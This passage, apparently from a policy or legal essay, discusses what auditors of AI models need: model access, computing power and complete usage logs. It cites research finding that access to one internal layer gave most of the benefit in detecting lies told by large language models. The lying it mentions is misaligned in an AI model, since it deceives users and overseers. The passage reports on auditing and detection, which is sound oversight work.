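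The value of deeper access to a model depended on the task. Extra queries and computing helped the auditor more than deeper access did in estimating how differently a model treated two groups of people. Access was decisive for catching swapped answers. For detecting lies by four large language models, access to one internal layer brought most of the benefit, and further layers added little.

The results are lower bounds, since a better-designed auditor might do more with the same resources. Goyal and colleagues did not test usage logs, though they suggest adding them as another resource. In a log audit, computing power can partly replace human readers, but it cannot recover queries that the custodian has deleted. A law on such audits should therefore require access to the complete log and let the auditor and custodian negotiate over other resources.

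A law that gives auditors access to records should also provide for the computing power to analyze them, which the Illinois Act does not mention. The outside investigators of OpenAI's agents relied on free credits from OpenAI. An auditor with a legal right to a million records but no budget for software to read them would have to use a small sample.
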